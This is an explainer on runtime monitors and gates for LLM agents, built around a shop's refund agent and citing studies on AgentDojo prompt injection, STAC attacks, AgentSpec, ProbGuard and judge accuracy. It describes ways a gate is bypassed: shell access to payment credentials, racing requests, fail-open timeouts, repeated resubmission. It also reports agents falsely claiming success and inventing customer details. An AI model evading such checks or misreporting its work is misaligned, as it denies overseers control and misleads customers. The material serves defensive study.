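□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The symbols read as follows:

- □ is "at every point in the run".
- ∀a is "for every action a".
- → is "if the part before the arrow is true, then so is the part after it".
- ◆ is "at some point up to now".

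The formula means that at every point in the run, if an action a is destructive, somebody has approved it at or before that point. The monitor looks for violations, which have the form destructive(a) ∧ ¬◆ approved(a), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

Much depends on what the letter a stands for. In their experiment it stood for the whole run, so one approval covered every later action in that run. That is too generous for refunds. The shop can bind the approval to the order o, the card c and the amount m, and let it expire after a day:

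□ ∀o, c, m. (request(o, c, m) → ◆[0, 24 h] approved(o, c, m))

The bracket limits ◆ to the last 24 hours. An approval for $120 no longer covers $210, or a different card. But the agent could still use the same approval twice. The operator S, read "since", closes this gap:

□ ∀o, c, m. (request(o, c, m) → (¬sent(o, c, m) S[0, 24 h] approved(o, c, m)))

This version reads: "If the agent requests this refund, then somebody approved it within the last 24 hours, and the software has not sent it to the payments service since." If the software holds each request until the monitor has checked it, the refund for the boots could go like this:

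| Time | Event | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent looks up the order | Lets it through, since the rule doesn't cover lookups |
| 14:01 | The agent requests $120 for the boots | Blocks it, since there is no approval |
| 14:02 | The agent writes that a manager has approved the refund | Records the message, but not as an approval |
| 14:03 | An employee approves $120 for this order and card | Records the approval |
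| 14:04 | The agent requests $210 by mistake | Blocks it, since the amount differs |
| 14:05 | The agent requests $120 | Sends the request to the payments service |
| 14:06 | The request times out and the agent tries again | Blocks it, since the agent has used the approval |

The rule uses "sent" instead of "paid" because, after the timeout, nobody knows at 14:06 whether the money moved. A rule that depended on a payment record would let the retry through. A person or program now has to read the ledger before issuing a new approval. The message at 14:02 has no effect because the monitor accepts approvals only from the system where employees enter them. Ferrando likewise doesn't count a model's statement that an action is approved as evidence of approval.

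### From tool calls to events

A monitor receives calls to tools with names such as "send_money", and these names must be translated into the terms of the rule. Kekatos and colleagues did this with keywords. For example, they classed a tool as destructive if its name contained "delete" or "cancel", and as financial if it contained "transfer" or "payment".

Keywords can misclassify tools. The keyword "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, also matched tools for the messaging service Slack, so the monitor counted them as approvals. It could also count tools that only read data as approvals or payments. When the researchers corrected both errors, the share of successful attacks that the monitor flagged in one collection rose from 61.6 to 70.1 percent, and the share of harmless runs it flagged fell from 31.7 to 29.3 percent. The corrected keywords still agreed exactly with hand-made labels for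 only 47 of 54 tool names. A shop whose agent has a dozen tools can instead classify each one by hand and block new tools until somebody has classified them.

One call can also make several facts true at once, such as a new order status and a new payment. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that these facts must reach the monitor as a single step. Otherwise, any limit the monitor counts in steps will drift unnoticed.

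### Replaying recorded attacks

To test how well general rules work, Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor. They wrote five rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The runs came from AgentDojo, where outsiders plant instructions in material that the agent reads, and from STAC, a collection of attacks whose steps look harmless individually.

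| Recorded runs | Share flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| 483 STAC attack chains, at the harmful last step | 71.8% |
| 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% |
| 123 AgentDojo runs without an attack | 29.3% (95% interval 22.0–37.8%) |
| AgentDojo banking tasks, successful attacks | 97.4% |
| AgentDojo banking tasks, runs without an attack | 79.2% |

The errors come from AgentDojo's recorded runs, which contain no approvals, so ◆ approved(a) is always false. The violation formula, destructive(a) ∧ ¬◆ approved(a), then reduces to destructive(a), and the monitor flags every action of a risky type, as a list of forbidden words would. Bank customers have good reasons to move money, so in banking the rules flag most legitimate runs along with the attacks. The monitoring software is an unlikely source of error, since an independently developed monitor flagged exactly the same STAC chains.

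None of the recordings has real timestamps either, so the monitor couldn't check time limits on them. The researchers wrote their own logs to show that such checks work. In one of these, the same data export passed 12 hours after the customer's consent and failed after 48 hours. This shows that the language can express time limits, but not how often such a rule would catch a real problem.

The 29.3 percent false-alarm rate is therefore a poor forecast for a company that gets approvals before its agent acts and records them, but it is a serious warning for a company without such records. If one run in a thousand contained a successful attack, and the monitor flagged 70.1 percent of those runs and 29.3 percent of the rest, only about one flag in 420 would point to a successful attack. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for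 blocking actions.

The recordings did contain one useful kind of history, which was the accounts the user had dealt with before. In two different runs, an agent might read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money, but pay a supplier who appears in the transactions in one run and an account that appears only in an email in the other. A rule about a single call, such as "no transfer above $500", cannot distinguish these runs because it doesn't take earlier steps into account.

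A rule that flagged every unapproved transfer caught 79.2 percent of the successful banking attacks and flagged 44 percent of the harmless runs. Limiting the rule to transfers to unknown accounts lowered these figures to 70 and 24 percent. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across recordings from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless runs. Because outsiders may manipulate what an agent reads, the monitor's list of known accounts should come only from sources that outsiders cannot write to.

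In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually just one call earlier. In another 17.7 percent, no rule fired until the harmful call itself, which is still early enough to block it if the software is holding the call. If the monitor only sends an alert, a person would have to react before the agent's next step, which is hardly realistic. Some of the early warnings may also have been false alarms, triggered by a legitimate part of the task that came before the attack.

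### What happens when a call breaks a rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, who is her son. The agent might know several Bobs, so the rule applies before every transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and asks the user to confirm if not. AgentSpec offers four responses:

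- It stops the run.
- It asks the user whether to go ahead.
- It carries out an action that somebody chose in advance.
- It tells the model which rule it broke and has it plan again.

Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe runs by a coding agent. In their detailed results, the rules flagged 333 of 422 attempts to run code, or 79 percent. The figure rises to 91 percent without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. People who inspected the flagged programs let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

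With a simulated household robot, the rules eliminated every hazardous action in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell only from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. These results are impressive, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, and a business can't know in advance every mistake its agent will make.

A language model can also write the rules. OpenAI's o1, now an older model, wrote rules that caught 87.26 percent of risky programs in unseen cases. For the household robot, its rules had a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent. Some rules were too narrow, covering only the sensitive files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, which stopped the robot from watering a plant. Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* against accepting model-written rules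 without formal validation. For the shop, a sensible minimum would be to test each new rule on a few dozen old refunds, both good and bad, before letting it block anything.

Checking the rules takes almost no time. In AgentSpec, each check took under 3 milliseconds, and the coding agent's runs averaged 25.4 seconds. Asking a user to confirm takes much longer.

### When blocking is guaranteed to work

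A monitor that only observes receives a copy of each event and can raise an alarm. A monitor that blocks, often called a gate, receives the request while other software holds it back. Many logging tools only let a monitor observe, and no monitor setting can change that.

Ferrando proves when a gate prevents every forbidden effect. Let u be the sequence of effects completed so far and x the effect that the agent now requests, so that ux is the sequence with x added at the end. L is the set of all sequences that the policy allows. It contains the empty sequence, and if it contains a sequence, it also contains every beginning of that sequence. The proof needs four assumptions:

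1. Every effect has to pass through a point where software holds it and consults the gate.
2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks x against the actual u.
3. The gate rejects x whenever ux is not in L.
4. If the gate rejects x or fails to answer, the software blocks x.

Under these assumptions, the completed effects always form a sequence in L. The proof is by induction, meaning that the claim holds at the start and every step preserves it:

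- Before the agent has done anything, u is empty, and the empty sequence is in L.
- Suppose that u is in L and the agent requests x. If the software blocks x, u stays the same. If it releases x, the gate must have accepted it, so ux is in L. Nothing else can have entered the sequence in the meantime, because every effect passes the gate and the gate handles one at a time.

The proof is short because the assumptions do most of the work, and each of them can easily fail in a real shop.

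Suppose the shop puts a gate in front of its refund tool, but the agent can also run commands on a computer that stores the password for the payments service. A refund sent by command bypasses the gate, so the monitor reports no violation. In the simulation by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, three tools could put a record in a restricted place without passing the check meant to prevent it. The shop can close this gap by keeping the password in the gateway, where the agent cannot read it.

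The second assumption fails when two requests race. Two copies of the agent might handle the same customer at the same moment, one by email and one by chat, and both request her $120 refund. If the gate checks both requests before the software sends either refund, the approval is still unused both times, so the gate accepts both. Each refund would be fine by itself, but the two together are not in L. To prevent this, the software has to check the approval and mark it as used in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

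The gate can also make mistakes when it lacks information. In one of Ferrando's tests, an agent needed approval to send an incident report. When he removed the incident numbers from the monitor's input, it accepted a report on one incident based on an approval for another. When he instead withheld the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports.

A fail-open setting breaks the fourth assumption. To avoid making customers wait, the shop might let requests through if the monitor doesn't respond within two seconds. If the monitor were overloaded, all requests would then go through unchecked. With the opposite setting, fail-closed, a broken monitor stops all refunds until someone repairs it. The shop could fail closed for refunds and fail open for order lookups.

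A gate can also be needlessly strict. In the example, a monitor for the rule "the agent never requests an unapproved refund" finds a violation at 14:01, and nothing later can undo it. If the software blocks requests whenever this monitor reports a violation, it will also block the approved refund at 14:05. Ferrando therefore distinguishes such monitors from gates that judge only whether the current request is acceptable, given what has happened. Clearing the monitor's memory after each rejection is a poor fix because it could also erase an approval or its withdrawal.

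### Predicting violations

Some unsafe situations develop gradually, and a rule that fires at the last moment may be too late. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that estimates the risk in advance. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. From recorded runs, the program estimates the probability of moving from state s to state s′:

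P(s → s′) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s))

Here n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from s to s′, n(s) is the total number of recorded moves from s, and k(s) is the number of states that could come next. If 30 of 180 moves from a state led to s′ and four next states are possible, the estimate is 31/184, or about 17 percent. The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it doesn't appear in the recordings.

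From these estimates, the program calculates the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state. It intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold, θ. The results for the household robot were:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the run below θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stops the run below θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Warns the model below θ = 0.9 and lets it plan again | 14.07% | 47.74% |

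The strictest monitor prevented most of the unsafe runs, but it also blocked more than four-fifths of the tasks that would otherwise have been completed. A warning allowed most of those tasks to be completed and cut unsafe runs by about two-thirds. A warning alone would be a weak safeguard for refunds, where one mistake can be costly.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the method in a driving simulator, on software that combines neural networks with hand-written control rules and has no language model. At a threshold of θ = 0.3, the monitor warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation and raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in one of the seven scenarios it warned only 0.01 seconds ahead. It gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, at θ = 0.7, but at that threshold it raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

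The estimates came from only 30 recorded runs per scenario or task, far fewer than a formal guarantee of their accuracy would require. The method also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. If the shop's states didn't include whether the customer had already been refunded, the prediction would be the same for a first refund request and a duplicate.

### What blocking does to the task

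When the gate blocks a bad refund, the customer is still waiting for her money, and whether she gets it depends on what the agent does next. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Verifier Tax*, using two small open models in 2,970 simulated conversations with airline and shop customers. In some set-ups, the agent's model also acted as a verifier, following separate instructions to check each proposed action before it took effect. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent got the reasons and could try again.

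In one set-up, this verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of the actions that broke the rules. Yet the share of tasks that agents completed without any violation was below 5 percent in most set-ups and never above 5.3 percent. Agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as they did without a verifier.

Blocking did not ruin the agents' work. Without a verifier, they completed at most 2.6 percent of tasks with no violations, and their overall success rate was much the same with one. The verifier mostly failed to turn bad runs into good ones. Sah and colleagues trace many violations to agents that made up customer details. In one run, a customer hesitated to share her information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, got into an account and completed the task. One model broke the rules in this general way in 93.7 percent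 of its shop conversations. This is hard to reconcile with a 94.1 percent interception rate, unless the rate leaves out most of the made-up details.

A rule that checks the conversation history would suit this problem better than a model's judgment. Before any lookup, a program could require that the name and postcode appear in the customer's own messages. Sah and colleagues propose a similar check on identifiers but haven't tested it.

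The experiment also had a fail-open setting, which carried out the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row. This happened in only 28 conversations, so it explains little of the result, but if a business copied the design, its agent could get a rejected proposal carried out by continuing to submit proposals.

Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest grade for certainty because it rests on one study. They also describe a system with the opposite result, Agent-C, which constrains the model while it is writing a tool call so that it produces a permitted one. With GPT-5, this raised rule compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent and task performance from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. In the simulation by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, four out of five runs in which the monitor refused an action still reached an acceptable outcome.

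These systems differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but an agent probably recovers more easily if it learns what would make its request acceptable. When the shop's software blocks the refund at 14:01, it could reply that the order has no approval and that the agent can ask the returns desk for it. If the reply says only "request denied", the agent may try another route.

Having a person approve small refunds can also cost more in staff time than the errors it prevents. The shop could let a program approve refunds when the order matches the warehouse's record of the return, and ask a person only when the amount is large, the parcel is missing, or the refund would go to a card other than the one used for the purchase.

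## What a runtime monitor cannot establish

A gate can stop a second refund for the boots, but it can't make the customer's bank credit the first one. A monitor can't always determine whether the bank ever will, because at any moment it has received only a finite beginning, or prefix, of one execution. The shop's systems keep running after the agent's final message, and whether the shop has kept a rule may depend on later events.

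### Rules that a finite record can settle

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation shows at some finite point in the execution, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite prefix of an execution can prove a violation, because the good thing could still happen. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a new, computer-checked proof of the classic theorem that every rule about infinite executions combines a safety property with a liveness property, though either may be trivial.

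*Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) defines three verdicts for a monitor. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the run keeps the rule, "false" if every continuation breaks it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Researchers call the run so far a good prefix if it justifies "true", a bad prefix if it justifies "false", and an ugly prefix if no continuation, however long, can lead to either verdict.

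"The agent never refunds the same return twice" is a safety property. A record with two refunds for the boots is a bad prefix. A record with one is normally inconclusive, since the agent could refund them again later. But if the customer's original payment was $120 for the boots alone, the payments service would reject any further refund of it. A monitor that takes this limit into account can output "true" for the boots after the first refund. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines verdicts this way, relative to the executions the system can produce.

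"Every refund eventually arrives" is a liveness property, and a monitor can do nothing with it. In symbols it is

□(r → ◇a)

where r means that the agent requests a refund, a means that the money arrives, and the white diamond ◇ means "now or at some later point". Take any finite record u, and consider two ways in which it could continue:

- The agent requests another refund, which never arrives. The shop has broken the rule.
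- All outstanding refunds arrive, and the agent never requests another. The shop has kept the rule.

The record u has one continuation that satisfies the property and another that violates it, so the monitor cannot justifiably return "true" or "false" after u. Since u could be any record, every prefix is ugly, including the empty one, meaning that no further observations can lead to a verdict. The monitor will therefore return "inconclusive" forever.

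A deadline changes this. "Every refund arrives within five days" is

□(r → ◇[0, 5 days] a)

and once five days have passed without the money, no later event can repair the violation. The deadline has turned the rule into a safety property.

Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, prove a general test for a standard logic with time limits. It looks at each "eventually" (more exactly, each "until") that has no time limit, and counts the negations in front of it. If all the counts are odd, a monitor can detect every violation. If all are even, it can confirm every success. To apply the test, replace "always" with "not eventually not". The rule without a deadline then becomes

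¬◇(r ∧ ¬◇a)

The outer ◇ is under one negation and the inner ◇ is under two, so the rule meets neither condition. With the deadline, only the outer ◇ counts, and it is under one negation, so a monitor can detect every violation.

It also matters whether a rule covers one refund or all of them:

| Rule | Can a finite record prove a violation? | Can a finite record prove success? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never refunds the same return twice | Yes, at the second refund | Only if another refund is impossible |
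| The refund for the boots eventually arrives | No | Yes, when it arrives |
| Every refund eventually arrives | No | No |
| The refund for the boots arrives within five days | Yes, after five days | Yes, when it arrives |
| Every refund arrives within five days | Yes, when one is late | No, while the agent can request more |

With a five-day deadline, a refund that arrives on the sixth day breaks the new rule, though it satisfies the old one. Stripe expects refunds to take about 5 to 10 business days, so the monitor would flag many that are on their way. The monitor also needs a timer because, as Bollig points out, a monitor driven only by events changes its verdict only when a new event arrives, and a lost refund may produce no event.

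Somebody also has to decide which event counts as the money's arrival. The shop can't see the customer's bank account, so it might use the status "succeeded" in the payments ledger. But that status can change to "failed" three weeks later. Bollig proves that a verdict of "true" is permanent, so the monitor, having correctly detected the "succeeded" status, would keep reporting success for a customer who never got her money.

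The word "monitorable" can also mislead. In one common definition, a rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, meaning that whatever has happened so far, later events could still settle whether the rule holds. The rule "the agent refunds only to the card that paid, and every refund eventually arrives" meets this definition because the agent could always pay the wrong card, which would violate the rule. Yet a monitor still cannot detect that a refund to the right card will never arrive. Amjad and colleagues use a similar construction to make any rule monitorable, by adding an event and counting every execution that contains it as satisfying the rule. A company should therefore ask which violations its monitor can detect, rather than whether the rule is monitorable.

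### One execution or all of them

Even for a safety property, a clean record covers only the situations that arose. If the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $1,000 and nobody asks for one that large in March, the monitor will report no violations that month, even if the approval system is broken.

A proof can cover executions that didn't occur. For example, two copies of the refund agent can race when they handle the same return, one by email and the other by chat. For each copy, the software reads the approval, marks it as used, and sends the refund if the approval was unused when read. The two sequences of three steps can interleave in 20 ways. In 12 of them, the software reads the approval for both copies before marking it for either, and the shop pays twice. If customers rarely use chat and email at the same moment, the shop's records may contain only harmless interleavings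 for months. Model checking would examine all 20 and find the fault before any customer triggered it.

Proof can also settle whether a system follows a rule that no monitor can check. Amara and colleagues note that the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is not monitorable, but that algorithms exist for checking it against a model of a system. The shop could prove that its software keeps retrying an unanswered refund request until the payments service responds, but it would have to assume that the service eventually does, because it couldn't prove that about somebody else's service.

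The model is the weak point of a proof. It may leave something out, or it may allow more behaviour than the real system has. Bollig describes models that allow extra behaviour deliberately, because nobody knows exactly what the system's surroundings will do. A model checker may then report a violation that could never happen. A monitor avoids both problems. For the refund agent, the most practical division is to prove what the shop can about the small program that handles approvals, and to monitor the agent, whose choices nobody can model precisely. Many clean runs support a statistical estimate of how often the agent fails, but they do not prove that it cannot fail.

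### When the rule or the record is wrong

A monitor may perfectly check a rule that is not what the shop needs. Dantas and colleagues warn that checking an unsafe plan against a faulty formal rule can find no violation, which gives false assurance. A very small fault can also make the monitor report a violation when the agent did nothing wrong. For example, the usual formal "until" in "no refund until the parcel arrives" also requires that the parcel eventually arrives, so a customer who decides to keep her boots would trigger a violation.

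Incomplete rules are harder to notice because they raise no alarms. Suppose the shop's rules limit refunds but don't cover gift cards. The agent refunds the $120 and then, to apologise for the delay, sends the customer a $120 gift card. The monitor accepts both actions. Reviewing its alarms would never reveal the gap, so somebody has to look at runs that it passed.

Some harm depends on what a message means, which the monitor's events don't record. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, but the agent drafts an email telling a customer that her 14-day return period has ended, and an employee skims the draft and approves it. The monitor receives an email event with the right recipient and a valid approval. An accurate email would produce the same event, so no rule about these events can distinguish the two emails. The shop could use a language model to check the text against the returns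 policy, but the model can make mistakes, and the monitor's verdict could be no more reliable than the model's output.

Effects can also happen outside the systems that send events to the monitor. If the gate blocks a refund, the agent might write to the returns desk to request it. If an employee then pays the customer by hand, the monitor receives only a permitted internal message.

In Bollig's account of diagnosis, an observer can still discover such a hidden event only if every execution that contains it eventually looks different from every execution that doesn't. A monitor that receives the ledger's entries can detect the manual refund later if it appears there, but not if the employee pays in cash and records nothing. Even when detection is certain, there may be no limit on how long it takes. In one of Bollig's examples, a system can behave normally for any length of time after an error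 before showing a sign of it. Comparing the ledger with the agent's log every night would limit the delay to about a day for refunds that appear in the ledger.

### Noisy records and late verdicts

The events that do reach a monitor may be incomplete or wrong. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory, the NASA mission with the Curiosity rover, sometimes arrive out of order. Missing data from drones can cause spurious readings, so engineers have to adjust the monitors by hand. Ferguson and colleagues model four types of noise: loss, repetition, reordering and corruption. Their effect depends on the rule, as two rules for the refund agent show:

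| Noise | "No return gets two refunds" | "An identity check comes before every refund" |
|---|---|---|
| An event goes missing | The monitor may miss a double refund | A missing check causes a false alarm, and a missing refund can hide a violation |
| An event appears twice in a row | A repeated refund causes a false alarm | No effect |
| Two neighbouring events change places | No effect | Either error is possible |
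| An event has the wrong content | Either error is possible | Either error is possible |

A monitor can correctly detect a violation but too late to prevent it. If the rule is "the agent never emails customer files to outsiders", the agent breaks it only when it sends the email, so a monitor that only observes will raise its alarm after the files have left. A gate avoids this by checking the request before the email is sent. But a gate can only block actions, so it cannot prevent violations by omission, such as a refund that is five days late.

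A gate can also approve the first half of a plan whose second half will fail. Dantas and colleagues point out that a monitor checking one action can't assess later actions the agent hasn't yet generated. An agent moving customer records to a new database might delete the old copy, with permission, and then find that the new database rejects half the records. The fault lies in the order of the steps, so only a rule written beforehand, such as "no deletion before a complete and tested copy exists", would have stopped the deletion.

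Code may cause harm long after the agent's run ends. Suppose the shop merged the shipping fix with the discount error still in it. The agent edited only permitted files, ran the tests and got an approval, so a monitor of its run found nothing wrong. The shop next offers coupons months later, in November, and thousands of customers get free shipping that it didn't intend to give. The error appears in the orders, so to catch it the shop would need a monitor on its checkout, with a rule about shipping charges. The rule's author would have to know that the $50 limit applies after discounts.

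### What monitoring can still contribute

Runtime monitors are still useful despite these limits, because the alternatives are often unavailable. Verifying a whole plan in advance requires a complete plan, and most agents decide on their next step only after reading the result of the last one. Checking in advance works well where the steps are fixed. AgentProof, a program described by Dantas and colleagues, examines the possible paths through an agent's workflow. It found structural defects in 27 percent of 18 workflows, and 55 percent failed a rule about human approval. The check took less than a second for workflows of up to 5,000 steps, but it can't cover steps that the agent invents along the way. For those, a monitor may be the best check available before each action takes effect, though a clean run still isn't evidence about other inputs.

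A company can partly combine the two methods. VeriGuard, a system from Google that Dantas and colleagues also describe, verifies a policy before deployment and then uses it to filter the agent's actions. The proof covers how the filter responds to every possible request, including a large refund that no customer asked for during a quiet month. Somebody must still write the policy in advance, and if it omits gift cards, the filter won't cover them.

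A rule can be worth monitoring even if a monitor can't fully settle it. Suppose a shop requires that its agent refund only to the card that paid, and that every refund eventually arrive. The shop can treat these as separate rules, blocking payments to other cards and setting a deadline for arrival. It could also accept provisional verdicts, which apply only if the execution stops now. Amjad and colleagues show that these can be arbitrary. If a light flashes on and off forever, the provisional verdict on "the light is on again and again" depends only on whether the light was on when last observed. For "every refund eventually arrives", the provisional verdict would be "broken" whenever a refund was outstanding, which at a busy shop is nearly always. A list of outstanding refunds, sorted by age, is more useful to the staff, though it isn't a verdict on the rule.

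A monitor that uses probabilities can give more information about an outstanding refund. Suppose that of 1,000 past refunds, 985 arrived within ten days, 10 more arrived within a year, and 5 still hadn't arrived by then. A new refund then has an estimated 0.5 percent chance of not arriving within a year. If it is still outstanding after ten days, the estimate rises to 5 in 15, or a third, which is high enough to justify calling the bank. AgentGuard, another system that Dantas and colleagues mention, builds a probabilistic model of an agent's behaviour while the agent is working and uses it to check statements about probabilities. Such estimates depend on the future resembling the past, so the figure of one third may no longer apply if the payments service changes banks. Even when the figure does apply, it doesn't show what happened to a particular customer's money.

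Research on noisy records can help a monitor draw firmer conclusions if the company knows which kind of noise it has. If the shop's log can lose events but never repeats or alters them, two recorded refunds for the boots prove a violation, but one does not rule out a second. If the log can repeat events but never loses or alters them, one recorded refund proves that there was no second one up to that point, and two may be a false alarm. A careful monitor would report the uncertain cases as "inconclusive", and the shop could then check the ledger. Handling noise better would not help with the email about the 14-day return period, because the monitor received that event exactly as it happened.

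## Choosing which runs people inspect

Some failures pass every automatic check, such as the email about the 14-day return period or the gift card that no rule covered. A person who reads the run can catch them, but there are usually far more runs than people have time to read. Suppose the shop's agent completes 1,000 runs a day and each takes six minutes to inspect properly. Inspecting them all would take 100 hours. If the staff have ten hours, they can inspect 100 runs, and the shop has to choose which ones.

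The simplest method is a random sample. If 70 of the 1,000 runs failed, 100 random inspections would find about 7 of them. To do better, the shop needs to rank its runs by how likely they are to have failed. It could use rules, such as "inspect any refund above $500". It could train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled past runs which features go with failure. Or it could use a model judge, a language model that reads the trace and gives a verdict, often with a confidence level that can be used to rank the runs.

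Rules work well for the failures their writers anticipated. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted six kinds of fault in correct runs at a simulated support desk. Eight rules caught every fault of four kinds and none of the other two, one of which was an invented promise at the end of the reply. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, and a simple search for text patterns missed 77 percent of them. When a rule can settle a question outright, as a query to the payments ledger can, the shop should apply it to every run and use the ten hours for what remains.

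### A study of false success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, by Laksh Advani, compares classifiers with model judges on 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Agents from eight model families served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They failed in 1,730 runs, judged by the final state of the database. Advani searched the final message of each failed run for claims of success such as "has been processed" and for admissions of failure such as "I'm unable to". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. In a sample of 200 false successes and honest failures, human labels matched the search results in 91.5 percent of cases.

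False success made up 45 to 48 percent of failures at the airline and the shop, where only the agent could change the records. It made up 3 percent at the telecom company, where the simulated customer could also verify the state. Independent verification may prevent false success, but the telecom company was the only domain that allowed it, had only 15 cases, and may differ from the others in other ways. The share also varied by model, from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose long written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action must have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

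The study repeats the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and music. AppWorld agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on wording. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8 percent of 1,879 failed runs. This figure covers older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and only the two of four agent designs that ever recorded a failure. It also leaves out runs that ended without a status, so it is a poor estimate for agents in general.

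Advani measures rankings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a method that gives each run a score, it equals

AUROC = P(a random false success scores higher than a random real success)

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the ranking is more often backwards than right.

| | Best model judge | Classifier, on tasks it was not trained on |
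|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| AppWorld | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The classifiers simply count words and pairs of words or, in AppWorld, the names of the agent's calls. They take about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better on tau2-bench. The judges were five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with several prompts. None scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, even when the prompt included the full task specification with the expected actions.

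The 0.95 is less useful to a company than the 0.83. In AppWorld, both methods had to separate false successes from failures that the agent had admitted, with no successful runs in the set. A company would already know about the admitted failures from the status field. It needs to find false successes among genuine successes, which only the 0.83 measures.

### What misled the judges

Confident wording raised a run's completion score by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the outcome. When the judges had to separate false successes from honest failures, their AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, below the 0.5 expected from chance, because they usually rated an honest admission of failure as worse than a false claim of success. The best judge reached its 0.64 with a prompt that hid the agent's final message.

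AppWorld runs have no closing message, and the judges treated long sequences of calls in these runs as a sign of success, even if the calls only read data. With a prompt stating that reading alone cannot complete a task that requires a change, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.39 to 0.54, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.37 to 0.27. A classifier has an advantage because it is trained on labelled outcomes, so it can learn that the word "successfully" is a sign of possible failure.

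On tau2-bench, however, the labels came partly from searching for phrases in the same text that the classifier reads, so the classifier might just be rediscovering those phrases. A version trained without the final messages did almost as well (0.92 compared with 0.93, on an easier test that included familiar tasks). This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because an agent may use similar phrases earlier in the run.

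Moving the classifier to a new business is harder. A classifier trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, reached only 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business raised the simplest classifier to between 0.79 and 0.83, but made a more complex one worse, leaving it close to guessing. If 7 percent of a company's runs are false successes, finding 50 of them at random takes about 700 inspections, or 70 hours at six minutes each. A company that can compare its agent's claims with a ledger gets many of these labels with almost no extra work.

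The wording of final reports can also stop being useful as agents change. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failed runs ended with a final report, and in every report the agent stated that it had verified all the requirements. If reports on successful runs contain the same statement, a classifier cannot use it to tell successful runs from failed ones.

### Newer judges

Several tests from late 2026 use newer judges than Advani's study did. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had GPT-4.1 mini judge 2,160 tau2-bench runs twice each. The model repeated its verdict 98.2 percent of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2 percent of the time, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed. A company that tests its judge only by rerunning it would therefore not learn whether the verdicts are correct.

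Two people also labelled 120 of the runs. In 11 of these, the agent changed the database when it should have left it alone, for example by cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. In 55, everything was correct. The results below include a simple rule that compares whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one.

| Method | Forbidden changes missed, out of 11 | Correct runs flagged, out of 55 |
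|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 0 | 40 |
| The rule | 0 | 2 |

The rule scored perfectly on the 11 largely because Im defined them as unexpected changes, which are what the rule checks for. In all, people judged the agent's decision about changing data to be wrong in 53 runs. The rule caught 24 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy, caught 34. The rule mostly missed changes that were due but had the wrong content or came at the wrong time. Using the rule also requires knowing in advance whether a request calls for a change. For a refund, that depends on whether the boots came back, which the warehouse's records can show.

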